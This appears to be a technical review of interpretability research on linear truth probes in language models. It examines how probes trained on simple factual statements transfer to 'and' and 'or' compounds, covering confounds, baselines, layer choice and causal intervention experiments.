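In Marks and Tegmark's templates, changing "and" to "or" also changes "both" to "either", so the model has information about the type of compound before it reaches the first claim. Dropping "both" and "either" would leave a one-word difference and make the comparison cleaner.

Swapping the order of the parts tests whether a probe relies on only one of them. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Japan" is false in either order, but a probe that uses only the second part would change its label from false to true when Dortmund comes first. Bürger and colleagues varied the order of the two answers in the Malacca type of disjunction. This keeps either position from being true more often, but they didn't compare the two orders of the same sentence. A probe that averages the parts gives the same score in both orders, so swapping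 them detects only probes that rely on one part.

### Facts the probe has already seen

A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on about 1,100 sentences, can fit almost any set of labels, including by learning which particular statements are true. This would raise its score on a test set that repeats those statements, even if it had found no general truth direction.

The published compound statements reuse the same simple statements many times. Bürger and colleagues built 500 two-part conjunctions from 164 statements about animals, so each statement appears about six times on average. Poulis and colleagues list 1,594 city conjunctions, which they split into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. If the parts are random draws from about 800 cities, a city in a test conjunction has roughly a 94% chance of also appearing in a training conjunction. Splitting by sentence therefore doesn't keep the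 facts in the training and test sets separate. To do that, researchers would have to divide the cities into two groups first, then build the training sentences from one group and the test sentences from the other.

Probes trained on atomic statements face the same issue. Bao and colleagues state that their training data covers the facts in their compounds. This is reasonable for testing only the change from atomic to compound statements, since unfamiliar facts can't explain a failure, but it makes a success harder to interpret.

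Some of the other experiments use different facts for training and testing. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on all the other sets, including the city compounds. Poulis and colleagues did something similar with probes trained on equations. No fact about a city can carry over from that training, so a high score on conjunctions would be good evidence against memorisation. Bürger and colleagues also trained directions on city statements and tested them on other topics. In all these tests, a probe can still average the truth of the parts, because averaging does not depend on having seen the facts in training.

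### Random directions and random weights

*CCS on compound sentences* uses a different kind of baseline, which keeps the trained model but replaces the trained probe with a random one. On Llama 2 70B, random probes averaged 58.4% accuracy on conjunctions and 56.4% on disjunctions, so a probe that scores 60% on these sets is barely better than the average random one. The random probes may score above 50% because the better of the two possible labellings is counted, as Burns and colleagues did for CCS.

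Giving the model random weights instead removes everything it learned in training. Bao and colleagues ran this check on activations from layer 12, training four kinds of probe on 70% of the animal statements and testing them on the rest. On the randomized model, the AUROCs were 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.58 for mass-mean probing, 0.50 for a support vector machine (a classifier that maximizes the gap between the two groups) and 0.52 for a small neural network. All four probes scored 1.0 on the trained model. The test set had only about 49 statements, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.08, and even 0.58 is consistent with guessing.

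This check is convincing for atomic statements about animals, but it doesn't cover compounds. Its probes had to classify statements that were not in their training data, whereas the compound test reuses the training facts. A model with random weights still passes some information about earlier words to the final token. If that information is enough to identify a training statement inside a compound, a probe could memorise which atomic statements are true and add up the results. It might then score well above 0.5 on compounds even though the model encodes no facts about animals.

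## Whether probes trained on simple statements work on compound ones

Probes trained on simple statements can usually tell true conjunctions from false ones. In several experiments they do worse on disjunctions, and the published results rule out some explanations for this without settling on one. Five studies provide the evidence:

| Study | Models | Layer | Training statements | Compounds tested | Score |
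|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 15 in the 13B model | city facts or number comparisons, with or without their opposites | "and", "or" | accuracy |
| Bürger and colleagues | mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12 | affirmative and negated statements on six topics | "and", "or" | accuracy, AUROC |
| Bao and colleagues | mainly Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | affirmative and negated statements on six topics | "and", "or" | AUROC |
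| Poulis and colleagues | mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | every layer | one task at a time: city facts, counting or equations | "and" | AUROC |
| Forum post on CCS and TruthfulQA | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B | 40 of 80 (Llama 2) | simple or compound answers | "and", "or" | accuracy |

### Transfer to conjunctions

The strongest result comes from probes trained on arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", half of which were off by up to 10, and tested them on three kinds of statement about cities: single facts, negated facts and conjunctions. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC over the three kinds was 0.96. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it must have been at least 0.86 on conjunctions, even allowing for rounding.

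A probe that perfectly detected whether one part was true, and ignored the other, would score only 0.79. A probe also can't learn facts about cities, or the association between a city and its country, from training on equations. But this probe could still have averaged the truth of the two parts.

Probes trained on single city facts also transferred well to conjunctions at layer 25, and Poulis and colleagues found the same in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two Gemma 2 models. But conjunctions of affirmative statements are an easy test, because a probe can pass it by detecting association instead of truth. The early-layer probes that ranked negated statements backwards had probably learned something like association. In "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany", both pairs of names are closely associated and the statement is true, so a probe that added up associations would also score it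 as true. A conjunction of two negated statements would be a harder test, but the city sets contain none.

Bao and colleagues covered more topics and more kinds of probe. They trained logistic regression, mass-mean, support vector and small neural network probes on 70% of the atomic statements from all six topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe's average score over three runs was above 0.5, a low threshold, on every topic for both "and" and "or" statements.

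Bao and colleagues chose the layer using the same variance ratio as Bürger and colleagues, and they included the conjunctions and disjunctions when calculating it. The compounds' labels therefore influenced the choice of layer, though not the probes' weights. This probably makes little difference to the result, but it means the test was not entirely blind.

Two studies found that probes transfer better in more capable models. Bao and colleagues found this on compounds across eight Llama models, from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Marks and Tegmark found it in accuracies averaged over many test sets, including the city compounds. Larger models could do better on compounds because they have learned more facts, even if they handle "and" and "or" no better. Each compound involves two facts, so if a model has learned 90% of the facts and the gaps are independent, it has learned both parts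 of only 81% of the conjunctions. If it has learned 99% of the facts, that share rises to 98%, with no change in how it handles "and".

### Why negated training statements help

When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements to a training set of affirmative city statements, the resulting direction separated true and false compounds better, even though the compounds in these studies of factual statements contain no "not". Their explanation for why probes fail on negation may also explain this improvement.

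They approximate the activation h of a simple statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones. Bürger and colleagues find both vectors by least squares.

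Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1) and μ is zero. True affirmative statements are then at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so a probe trained on them learns the direction (1, 1). True negated statements are at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). Both score 0 along (1, 1), so the probe can't tell them apart. If t_P were longer than t_G, the probe would score false negated statements higher than true ones. Adding negated statements to the training set changes the probe's direction to (1, 0), which separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements.

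Compounds might benefit because their truth doesn't show up along t_P as it does for simple affirmative statements. Bürger and colleagues found this for comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", where true and false statements separate along t_G but not along t_P. If conjunctions behave the same way, a probe trained only on affirmative statements would still rank true conjunctions above false ones on average, but its t_P component would add noise. Plotting conjunctions along the two directions would test this guess.

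Marks and Tegmark also added negated city statements to a training set of affirmative ones. Average accuracy across their test sets improved, but mostly because the probes got better at negated statements about Spanish words. So the benefit for compound statements may have been small in the Llama-2 models.

### Whether compounds need a direction of their own

Bürger and colleagues found that adding compound statements to the training data brought only a marginal improvement over training on affirmative and negated statements. If compounds had a separate truth direction, adding them should have helped much more. They also averaged the activations of true statements and of false statements for each topic and kind of statement, then looked for the main directions in which these averages varied. They found two prominent directions with affirmative and negated statements alone, and adding conjunctions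 and disjunctions didn't produce a third.

Another of their experiments suggests that the activations of compounds contain some truth-related information outside the two shared directions, t_G and t_P. They removed t_G and t_P from the training activations and trained a new direction on what was left. When trained on affirmative and negated city statements, this direction still worked for cities but failed on other topics. When they added city conjunctions to the training data, it also worked for conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics, so the extra information isn't specific to cities. It might be a separate signal for the truth of compounds, or a count of the true parts. Bürger and colleagues consider it minor because it adds little to classification.

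They used the two-direction picture to build a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It first finds t_G, then uses logistic regression to find a direction that separates negated from affirmative statements. It reduces each statement to its position along these two directions, and a second logistic regression classifies the statement as true or false from those two numbers. This lets the threshold along t_G depend on whether the statement looks affirmative or negated.

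When the probes were trained only on affirmative and negated statements, TTPD was more accurate than logistic regression and CCS on both conjunctions and disjunctions. On new topics, logistic regression was slightly more accurate than TTPD, which averaged 93.9%. Logistic regression is less reliable when the form of the statement changes. On number comparisons with "larger" and "smaller", TTPD reached 98% and 99%, while logistic regression reached 90% and 92% and varied by more than 10 percentage points between training runs. A probe that does well on new topics can therefore still be a poor choice for compound statements.

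### The choice of layer

When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of Llama-2-13B at successive layers, true and false conjunctions separated at later layers than true and false simple statements did. They suggest that the model works up from surface features to more abstract ones. But the plots show only the two directions along which the activations vary most, so they show when truth becomes a major source of variation, and a trained probe might find it earlier.

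Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on conjunctions became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers, much like probes for single facts. By layer 25, the direction of the conjunction probe accounted for 29% of the variance in activations for conjunctions, compared with 17% for single facts and 14% for negated ones. Either a stored truth value for the whole conjunction or a sum of its two parts' truth values could produce these results.

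High scores on the training task don't reveal whether a layer is a good one for transfer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in simple statements lay along each of the two directions that Bürger and colleagues identified:

| Layer | General truth direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 10% | about 38% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |

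By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

Bürger et al. and Bao et al. tested compound statements at layer 12, in closely related models. At that layer, a truth direction learned from simple statements may still be mixed up with polarity. The same probes might do better on compounds a few layers later, especially if the model needs extra layers to combine two facts.

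### Asking the model to judge the statement

In most of these experiments, the model reads only a statement and is not asked whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues also ran a version with the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. In that version, they probed the colon instead of the full stop.

For single facts, negated facts and conjunctions, the truth directions with and without the question were almost orthogonal. Logistic regression can find very different directions for the same feature, so this alone doesn't mean that the model represents truth differently. But when Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to statements inside the question, AUROC dropped sharply in some layers for single and negated facts. They report no such drop for conjunctions. Anyone using a truth probe on a chat model should still test it with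 the prompts the model will receive.

The question also helped some probes transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to the three kinds of city statement without the question but averaged 0.96 with it. Probes trained on equations with one operation improved from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting tasks.

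Extra words alone did not have this effect. Replacing the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright", or with an instruction to read the sentence, left transfer between tasks about the same as with bare statements. Keeping the question but dropping the cue "Answer:" gave directions close to those for bare statements. So the effect seems to depend on both the question and the cue.

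One possible reason is that at "Answer:" the model is already preparing its reply, so a probe there could pick up the coming "yes" or "no", which would be the same for an equation and a conjunction, instead of a truth value stored with the statement. Marks and Tegmark found that swapping activations affected the model's answer both at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt, so the two places may well hold different information. If the probe is picking up the coming answer, good transfer when the prompt includes the question is evidence that the model can judge conjunctions, but weaker evidence that it does so without the question.

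### More than two facts

None of the five studies tests three statements joined with "and". The closest tests are counting tasks from Poulis and colleagues. The two-city version uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". The harder versions list five cities, or six cities and two countries.

Probes trained and tested on the two-city task reached an AUROC of about 1. On the five-city task, the same probes scored only 0.57, while probes trained on that task reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about the truth of the five-city statements, but it did not lie along the two-city direction. Poulis and colleagues also tried lists of three and four cities. Performance fell at three cities and only slightly further with longer lists. They conclude that the difficulty comes from having to count at all, since the two-city version only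 requires checking that both cities are in the country.

A second explanation is that the longer lists require different logic. A sum and a threshold can determine whether a conjunction is true, but "Exactly 2 of 5" is true when two parts are true and false when fewer or more are. If n cities are in the country and the number in the statement is k, a weighted sum can at best track n − k, which is 0 for true statements and positive or negative for false ones. When the number in the false statements is too high as often as it is too low, a score based on n − k has an AUROC of 0.5.

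A probe that learned from two-city lists to count how many cities are in the country would therefore do badly on longer lists, even if the model counted perfectly. This fits both the score of 0.57 and the drop at three cities, where checking that every city is in the country is no longer enough. It doesn't explain why probes trained on five-city lists reach only 0.82, so the model may also have trouble with the task or may not store the result in a linear form.

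Statements with "at least" would help to show whether the problem with "exactly" is the form of the logic or the number of facts. "At least 2 of the following cities are in France" needs only a sum and a threshold, however long the list is. If probes trained on two-city statements transferred to it, the problem would be the form of the logic. If they failed, the number of facts would be the more likely cause. Conjunctions of three or more statements would provide the same test.

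### What the CCS scores say about transfer

The forum post on CCS and TruthfulQA is the only one of the five studies that gives a full grid of transfer scores between simple statements, conjunctions and disjunctions. Its prompts contain a few worked examples, then ask whether an answer is correct and end in "True" or "False". The table gives average accuracies in percent:

| Probe | Llama 2: simple | Llama 2: "and" | Llama 2: "or" | Llama 3: simple | Llama 3: "and" | Llama 3: "or" |
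|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS trained on simple answers | 75.9 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 61.0 |
| CCS trained on conjunctions | 60.5 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 57.9 |
| CCS trained on disjunctions | 71.9 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| CCS trained on all three | 70.7 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 59.5 |
| Logistic regression trained on the tested kind | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
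| Random probe | 60.2 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 55.1 |

In Llama 2, a CCS probe trained on simple answers scores only about 1 percentage point lower on conjunctions than on simple answers, and 13 points higher on conjunctions than the probe trained on them. Its score drops 12 points on disjunctions but is still slightly higher than that of the probe trained on disjunctions. The author concludes that CCS probes trained on simple statements are unlikely to transfer to compound ones in Llama 2, but the conjunction results contradict this.

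In Llama 2, CCS works poorly when trained on compound statements. Without labels, CCS can find any feature that consistently differs between the "True" and "False" versions, and on conjunctions it often seems to have found the wrong one. The probe trained on conjunctions does no better than a random probe on simple answers. This problem disappears in Llama 3, where all four CCS probes score between 74% and 76% on both simple answers and conjunctions, so they have probably found similar directions.

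The author also counted the questions for which a probe classified every version correctly. Among the questions that probes trained on simple answers got entirely right in Llama 2, probes trained on conjunctions also got 36% entirely right on average, and probes trained on disjunctions got 32%. In Llama 3, the figures were 78% and 51%. These averages are rough because results varied by 27 to 43 points between runs.

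Logistic regression reaches about 97% on everything, so a linear probe trained with labels can separate the disjunctions almost perfectly. This figure may overstate the best a linear probe can do on new questions. TruthfulQA answers appear in several compounds, and the post doesn't say whether the author kept all statements about a question on the same side of the train/test split. If the author didn't, the probe could have relied on having seen the answers in training.

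The scores for disjunctions are still strange. In Llama 3, a CCS probe trained on disjunctions gets 74% on simple answers and 76% on conjunctions, but only 60% on disjunctions. The probe has found a direction that tracks truth in simple answers and conjunctions but matches the labels of disjunctions poorly.

### Four explanations for the weaker results on disjunctions

Bao and colleagues also found that their probes did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for the topics of animals, chemical elements and Spanish words. One of the two researchers who built the original set of city disjunctions later wrote in a forum discussion that probes had never transferred well between it and the other sets, in either direction, and that he didn't know why.

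At least four things could cause such a gap, and they predict different scores in the four truth cells of a disjunction:

| Explanation | TT | TF and FT | FF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads "or" as exclusive | low | high | low |
| The threshold is wrong for "or" | high, but shifted | high, but shifted | low, but shifted by the same amount |
| The probe averages the parts | high | in the middle | low |
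| The model misjudges disjunctions | overlaps with FF | overlaps with FF | overlaps with the true cells |

An exclusive reading of "or" can't explain the gap that Bao and colleagues found. No disjunction in any of the three topics has two true parts, so the inclusive and exclusive readings agree on every sentence.

Only 17% of the true statements in the original city disjunctions are TT. If a probe ranked everything else perfectly but gave TT statements the same scores as FF ones, its AUROC would be 0.83 + 0.17/2, or about 0.91. An exclusive reading of "or" could therefore cause only a modest drop on these sentences.

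The post suggests that a mixture of inclusive and exclusive readings of "or" may explain the TruthfulQA result. As a rough check, suppose the Llama 3 probe would get 75% of disjunctions right, as it does for conjunctions, but an exclusive reading reverses its scores when both parts are true (TT), so it gets only 25% of those right. If s is the share of TT cases among all disjunctions, accuracy is 75% − 50% × s, and an accuracy of 61% requires s = 28%. Since half of the disjunctions are true, 56% of the true ones would have to join two correct answers. This is possible, but the post doesn't report the actual share.

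A wrong threshold can lower accuracy but not AUROC, so it can't explain the gap that Bao and colleagues found either. It also can't explain the CCS scores if "or" shifts the "True" and "False" versions of a sentence equally. CCS in effect calls a statement true when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, and adding the same amount to both scores before σ is applied doesn't change which is larger.

The placement of the threshold could affect the accuracies that Bürger and colleagues report. Even on simple city statements, TTPD labelled about 200 of 1,496 statements true when they were false, which gives an accuracy of about 87%. Yet it scored every true statement above every false one, which gives an AUROC of 1. The wording of compounds could easily shift the scores by more than the shift that caused these errors. Reporting AUROC next to accuracy for each set of compounds would show how much of any shortfall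 comes from the threshold.

A probe that averages the parts could be much more accurate on conjunctions than on disjunctions, or the reverse. It gives a middling score to statements with one true part and one false part (TF and FT). If that score falls below the threshold, the probe labels every conjunction correctly, but only half of the disjunctions if none of them has two true parts (TT). If the score falls above the threshold, the probe labels every disjunction correctly, but only 59% of the conjunctions.

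In AUROC, averaging predicts almost no gap. Without noise, it ranks both kinds of compound perfectly. With noise, conjunctions have a slight advantage in the sets that Bao and colleagues used. About 17% of the false conjunctions have no true part and are therefore two steps away from the true ones, while every true disjunction is only one step away from the false ones. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large in every cell, then

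AUROC for "or" = Φ(x)

AUROC for "and" = 0.83 Φ(x) + 0.17 Φ(2x)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and x measures the size of one step relative to the noise. If disjunctions score 0.80, conjunctions score 0.83. The difference never reaches 0.03 for any value of x. A probe that reads only one part would have a similarly small gap, with 0.79 for conjunctions and 0.75 for disjunctions. Since Bao and colleagues call the difference notable, it is probably larger than this, and neither shortcut alone is likely to explain it.

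Averaging fits the CCS scores better. If one correct answer out of two is not enough for the label "true", averaging predicts that a probe trained on simple answers will do about as well on conjunctions and much worse on disjunctions. The reversed scores would then be in TF and FT, so by the same arithmetic as before, 56% of the true disjunctions would have to contain exactly one correct answer. Scores for each truth cell would distinguish averaging from an exclusive reading, which puts the errors in TT instead.

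Bao and colleagues suggest that their gap arises because the model misjudges disjunctions. This is hard to reconcile with the 97% that logistic regression reaches on TruthfulQA disjunctions, but that result doesn't rule it out, because a linear probe trained with labels can combine the truth of the parts itself. The explanation is also compatible with the finding by Bürger and colleagues that adding compound statements to the probe's training data barely helps. If a probe does poorly on disjunctions even after training on them, the fault may be in the model's activations.

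However, Bao and colleagues list animals, elements and Spanish words among the topics with a notable gap, and leave out cities and inventors. The disjunctions have the same structure in all five topics, so a general difficulty with "or" should affect them all. Something about the facts, or about how the wrong alternatives were chosen, probably contributes.

The choice of layer could also be responsible. Bao and colleagues tested all their Llama-3.1-8B compounds at layer 12, and the model may finish processing "or" statements at a later layer than "and" statements, or finish later for some topics than for others. Poulis and colleagues' layer-by-layer method would reveal this, but they tested only "and" statements. Applying it to "or" statements, and asking the model directly whether each one is true, would help to distinguish statements the model finishes processing after layer 12 from those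 it gets wrong.

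## Whether the truth of each part stays readable and is used

High probe scores on conjunctions don't show whether the model keeps track of each part. Li and colleagues tested this directly and report that they could decode the truth value of each part independently of that of the whole conjunction, and that intervening on one part inside the model changes the truth value of the whole. They conclude that language models can use representations of propositions compositionally, which they call the linear compositionality hypothesis.

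The two results fit the claims that the truth of each part is readable and that the model uses it, but the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. For now, both claims rest on an abstract, which the Society for Computation in Linguistics (2026) lists separately from the full papers in its June 2026 proceedings. The abstract doesn't name the models or layers or report effect sizes, and it covers "and" but not "or".

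### Reading one part without the other

The significance of the first result depends on which token is probed. In "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany", the activations at "France" contain nothing about Dortmund. A probe there is in effect applied to an atomic statement, so it will probably succeed whether or not the model combines the two parts. Finding the first part's truth value at the final token would be more informative, because it would mean that the model still has this value after processing the whole conjunction.

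A probe for the truth of the first part must also detect that truth and not something correlated with it. Scoring the probe only on false conjunctions rules out one that detects only whether the whole conjunction is true. But if a false conjunction has a true first part, its second part must be false. A probe trained on false conjunctions could therefore identify true first parts by detecting false second parts.

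A probe that uses this shortcut, detecting only whether the second part is false, would predict the truth of the first part well among false conjunctions. In the city conjunctions of Marks and Tegmark, 70.7% of the false conjunctions with a false first part have a true second part, so the probe would reach an AUROC of 0.707 + 0.293/2 = 0.85, counting ties as half. If the three kinds of false conjunction were equally common, it would reach 0.75.

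To avoid the problem, researchers can compare two cells that differ only in the part of interest:

| Part to read | Cells to compare with "and" | Cells to compare with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| First | TF and FF | TT and FT |
| Second | FT and FF | TT and TF |

In each comparison, neither the other part nor the whole compound changes truth value, so a probe that tracks only one of them scores 0.5. The 1,500 published city conjunctions should include about 311 in TF and 129 in FF, enough to run this test without writing new sentences.

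### How to intervene on one part

Even a clean result on this test would not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Research on grammar has addressed the same problem by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on its output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an early experiment that trained a probe to detect whether a subject was singular or plural, then used the probe to adjust the activations. The model became better at choosing the matching verb form, which is evidence that it used the information. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that changes how a model encodes one grammatical feature, leaves the rest of the activation intact, and measures how the model's word predictions change.

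The same approach works for the truth of one part. Suppose the prompt is "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. This statement is:", and the researcher wants to make the first part false inside the model:

1. Find the mass-mean truth direction θ for atomic statements at some layer.
2. Run the model on the prompt up to that layer.
3. Subtract θ from the activation at "France", which moves it about as far as the distance between an average true statement and an average false one. Leave the text and all other activations unchanged.
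4. Run the remaining layers, where later tokens can draw on the altered activation through attention.
5. Measure how much less strongly the model favours TRUE over FALSE as the next word.

The choice of layer also matters. If the researcher changes the truth of the first part at a layer where later tokens already contain it, the answer will stay the same even though the model used that part. Testing a range of layers guards against this. Researchers can also subtract a random vector of the same length as a control, because any large disturbance could make the model less confident.

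If the model combines the parts logically, flipping the first part should have these effects:

| Cell before | Cell after | Answer with "and" | Answer with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT | FT | changes to false | stays true |
| TF | FF | stays false | changes to false |
| FT | TT | changes to true | stays true |
| FF | TF | stays false | changes to true |

Turning a true conjunction false by subtracting θ is weak evidence on its own, because the subtraction might make the model more inclined to answer FALSE whatever the statement. If so, it would also push a disjunction in the TT row towards FALSE, even though its answer should stay the same. The rows in which nothing should change are therefore as important as the others. Li and colleagues report in their abstract that intervening on a part affects the truth value of the whole, but they don't say there whether the answer stayed the same where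 it should.

A large effect can also occur without changing the answer. Suppose the log-odds of TRUE against FALSE are 6 for a disjunction in TT and 2 for one in TF, and the intervention lowers both by 3. The probability of TRUE falls from 0.998 to 0.95 in the first case and from 0.88 to 0.27 in the second. Only the second answer changes, as the truth table requires, even though the log-odds fell by the same amount in both cases. This model would be using the first part, but by adding up evidence and applying a threshold. Reporting the log-odds for each cell would reveal this.

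### When the prompt states the truth values

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied an easier version of the problem, in which the prompt states the truth values and the model has to combine them without recalling any facts. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is", which the model has to complete with "True" or "False". The prompts cover eleven rules of propositional logic, and about half of them require an intermediate step. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

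For nearly every prompt, Chen and colleagues made a second version, changing the stated facts so that the correct answer changed. In the example above, B would become true. They then used activation patching, copying activations from the original run into the run on the changed prompt, one token and layer at a time. They measured how much this changed the probability of the original answer minus that of its opposite.

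The location of this information shifted across the model's layers. When the facts came before the logical expression, copying had the most effect at the words "True" and "False" in the early layers, at the end of the expression in the middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Copying at other tokens had almost no effect. This suggests that the model passes the stated values to the expression, then passes some information from there to the answer.

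To check whether this order just follows the order of the text, Chen and colleagues also put the expression before the facts. The activations in the expression are then identical in both runs, because the fact that differs comes later, so copying them can have no effect. The words "True" and "False" still mattered most in the early layers, and the end of the prompt still mattered most in the late ones.

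Copying the activations at the stated values, "True" and "False", still shifted the answer in the late layers, and the effect was larger for rules that were harder for the model. The correlation between difficulty and this late effect averaged 0.45 across the four models and two prompt orders. So the models don't always reduce the parts to a single truth value and then stop using them.

Chen and colleagues also identified attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, that attend to the earlier words "True" and "False". They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, disabling 64 of these heads reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.74 on a scale from −1 to 1. Disabling 64 random heads from outside the selected groups raised it by 0.04. The researchers had first selected heads whose removal hurt performance,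 which exaggerates this contrast, but the result does show that the damage carries over to new prompts. The results were less clear in the other model families. In Mistral, disabling random heads also hurt performance, and in Llama, disabling different types of head had nearly the same effect.

These experiments are good evidence that models can combine truth values given in the text. They also make it unlikely that the models just add up how much truth the prompt contains, because some of the rules involve "not". In "(not A or not B)", for example, making B false can make the whole expression true. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts where the model answered both versions correctly, so on these pairs the models responded in the right direction when the facts changed.

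That selection also limits the result. With the facts first, it kept 75% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. The experiments also leave out half of the logic, because the two versions in every pair have different correct answers. They never test, for example, whether "A and B" stays false when B is made false and A is already false. Chen and colleagues add that they don't know what the layers between the attention layers compute, and the logical operation might happen there.

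The findings also may not extend to facts that the model has to recall. The model can copy the value "False" from "B is False", but to evaluate "Paris is in Peru" it has to compare the sentence with facts it learned in training. Replacing "B is False" with "B is the claim that Paris is in Peru" would add this step and leave the rest of the experiment unchanged.

### The first part as context for the second

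Changing one part could also affect the answer by changing how the model judges the other part. After "Paris is in Peru", a model might treat the text as unreliable and rate whatever comes next as less likely to be true. The first part would then affect the answer to a conjunction even if the model never applied the rule for "and".

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model might learn to track whether statements are true because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether a text has been accurate so far can therefore predict the next words better.

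To test the idea, they trained a small model on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. For example, the subjects could stand for the capital of France and Churchill's nationality, and the correct attributes would be "Paris" and "British". In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. When the first attribute was wrong, the model could therefore predict that the second would be random too.

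When 99% of the sequences were correct, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. It gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1, even when the first was wrong. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a wrong first attribute.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified model. The model adds the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the one in the text. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalisation step then rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges what remains, including the prediction for the next attribute. That prediction is therefore more confident after a true statement. In this simplified model, the truth direction exists because the truth of one statement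 helps to predict the next.

There is some evidence of a similar effect in Llama-3-8B. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete factual sentences about the languages people speak, after either true or false sentences of the same kind. In one comparison, the correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after false sentences than after true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again, even when the preceding sentences were false. So intervening along a truth direction can affect how a model handles a neighbouring claim, even when no "and" joins the two claims.

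Their evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. They used 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as certainly false, and pairs of false events from the same article were about twice as common as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so "The minister did not resign" contains a "false" event even if the sentence is true. The result therefore shows that denials cluster, not that false claims do. Ravfogel and colleagues also say that their mechanism is probably not the only one that produces truth directions.

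A simple calculation shows how well the context explanation could fit the results on compounds. Let a and b be the truth values of the first and second parts, with +1 for true and −1 for false, and suppose the final truth score is b + a/2. The model mostly judges the second part but adjusts for whether the first was true:

| Cell | Score |
|---|---|
| TT | 1.5 |
| FT | 0.5 |
| TF | −0.5 |
| FF | −1.5 |

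TT has the highest score and FF the lowest, so when conjunctions and disjunctions are tested separately, this score ranks every true statement above every false one. The truth of the first part is also readable from the score, because TF and FF have different scores. If the model answers TRUE when the score is above 1, making the first part of a true conjunction false changes the answer to FALSE. A model that doesn't distinguish "and" from "or" could therefore produce both results that Li and colleagues report.

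### How much context changes truth scores

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how earlier statements affect truth probes. It tested versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on premises followed by a claim, called the hypothesis. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. They contradict the hypothesis, which is that the city has its shortest period of daylight in June.

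In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave hypotheses from this set of science questions an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared alone, 0.78 after premises that supported them, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. But unrelated premises typically changed a score about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters changed it slightly more than relevant ones. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved these errors.

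Schouten and colleagues found that a probe's score for a sentence changes when an unrelated premise comes before it. In the compound "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany", the first part is an unrelated premise for the second, so the second part's score may change just because another sentence comes before it. They compared unrelated premises with no premises but didn't compare true unrelated premises with false ones, so their result doesn't show that the truth of the unrelated text affects the score.

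They also moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along a truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, then used the same direction to score the hypothesis. Hypotheses that followed from the premises became less likely, and hypotheses that contradicted them became more likely. The largest average change was about 10 percentage points.

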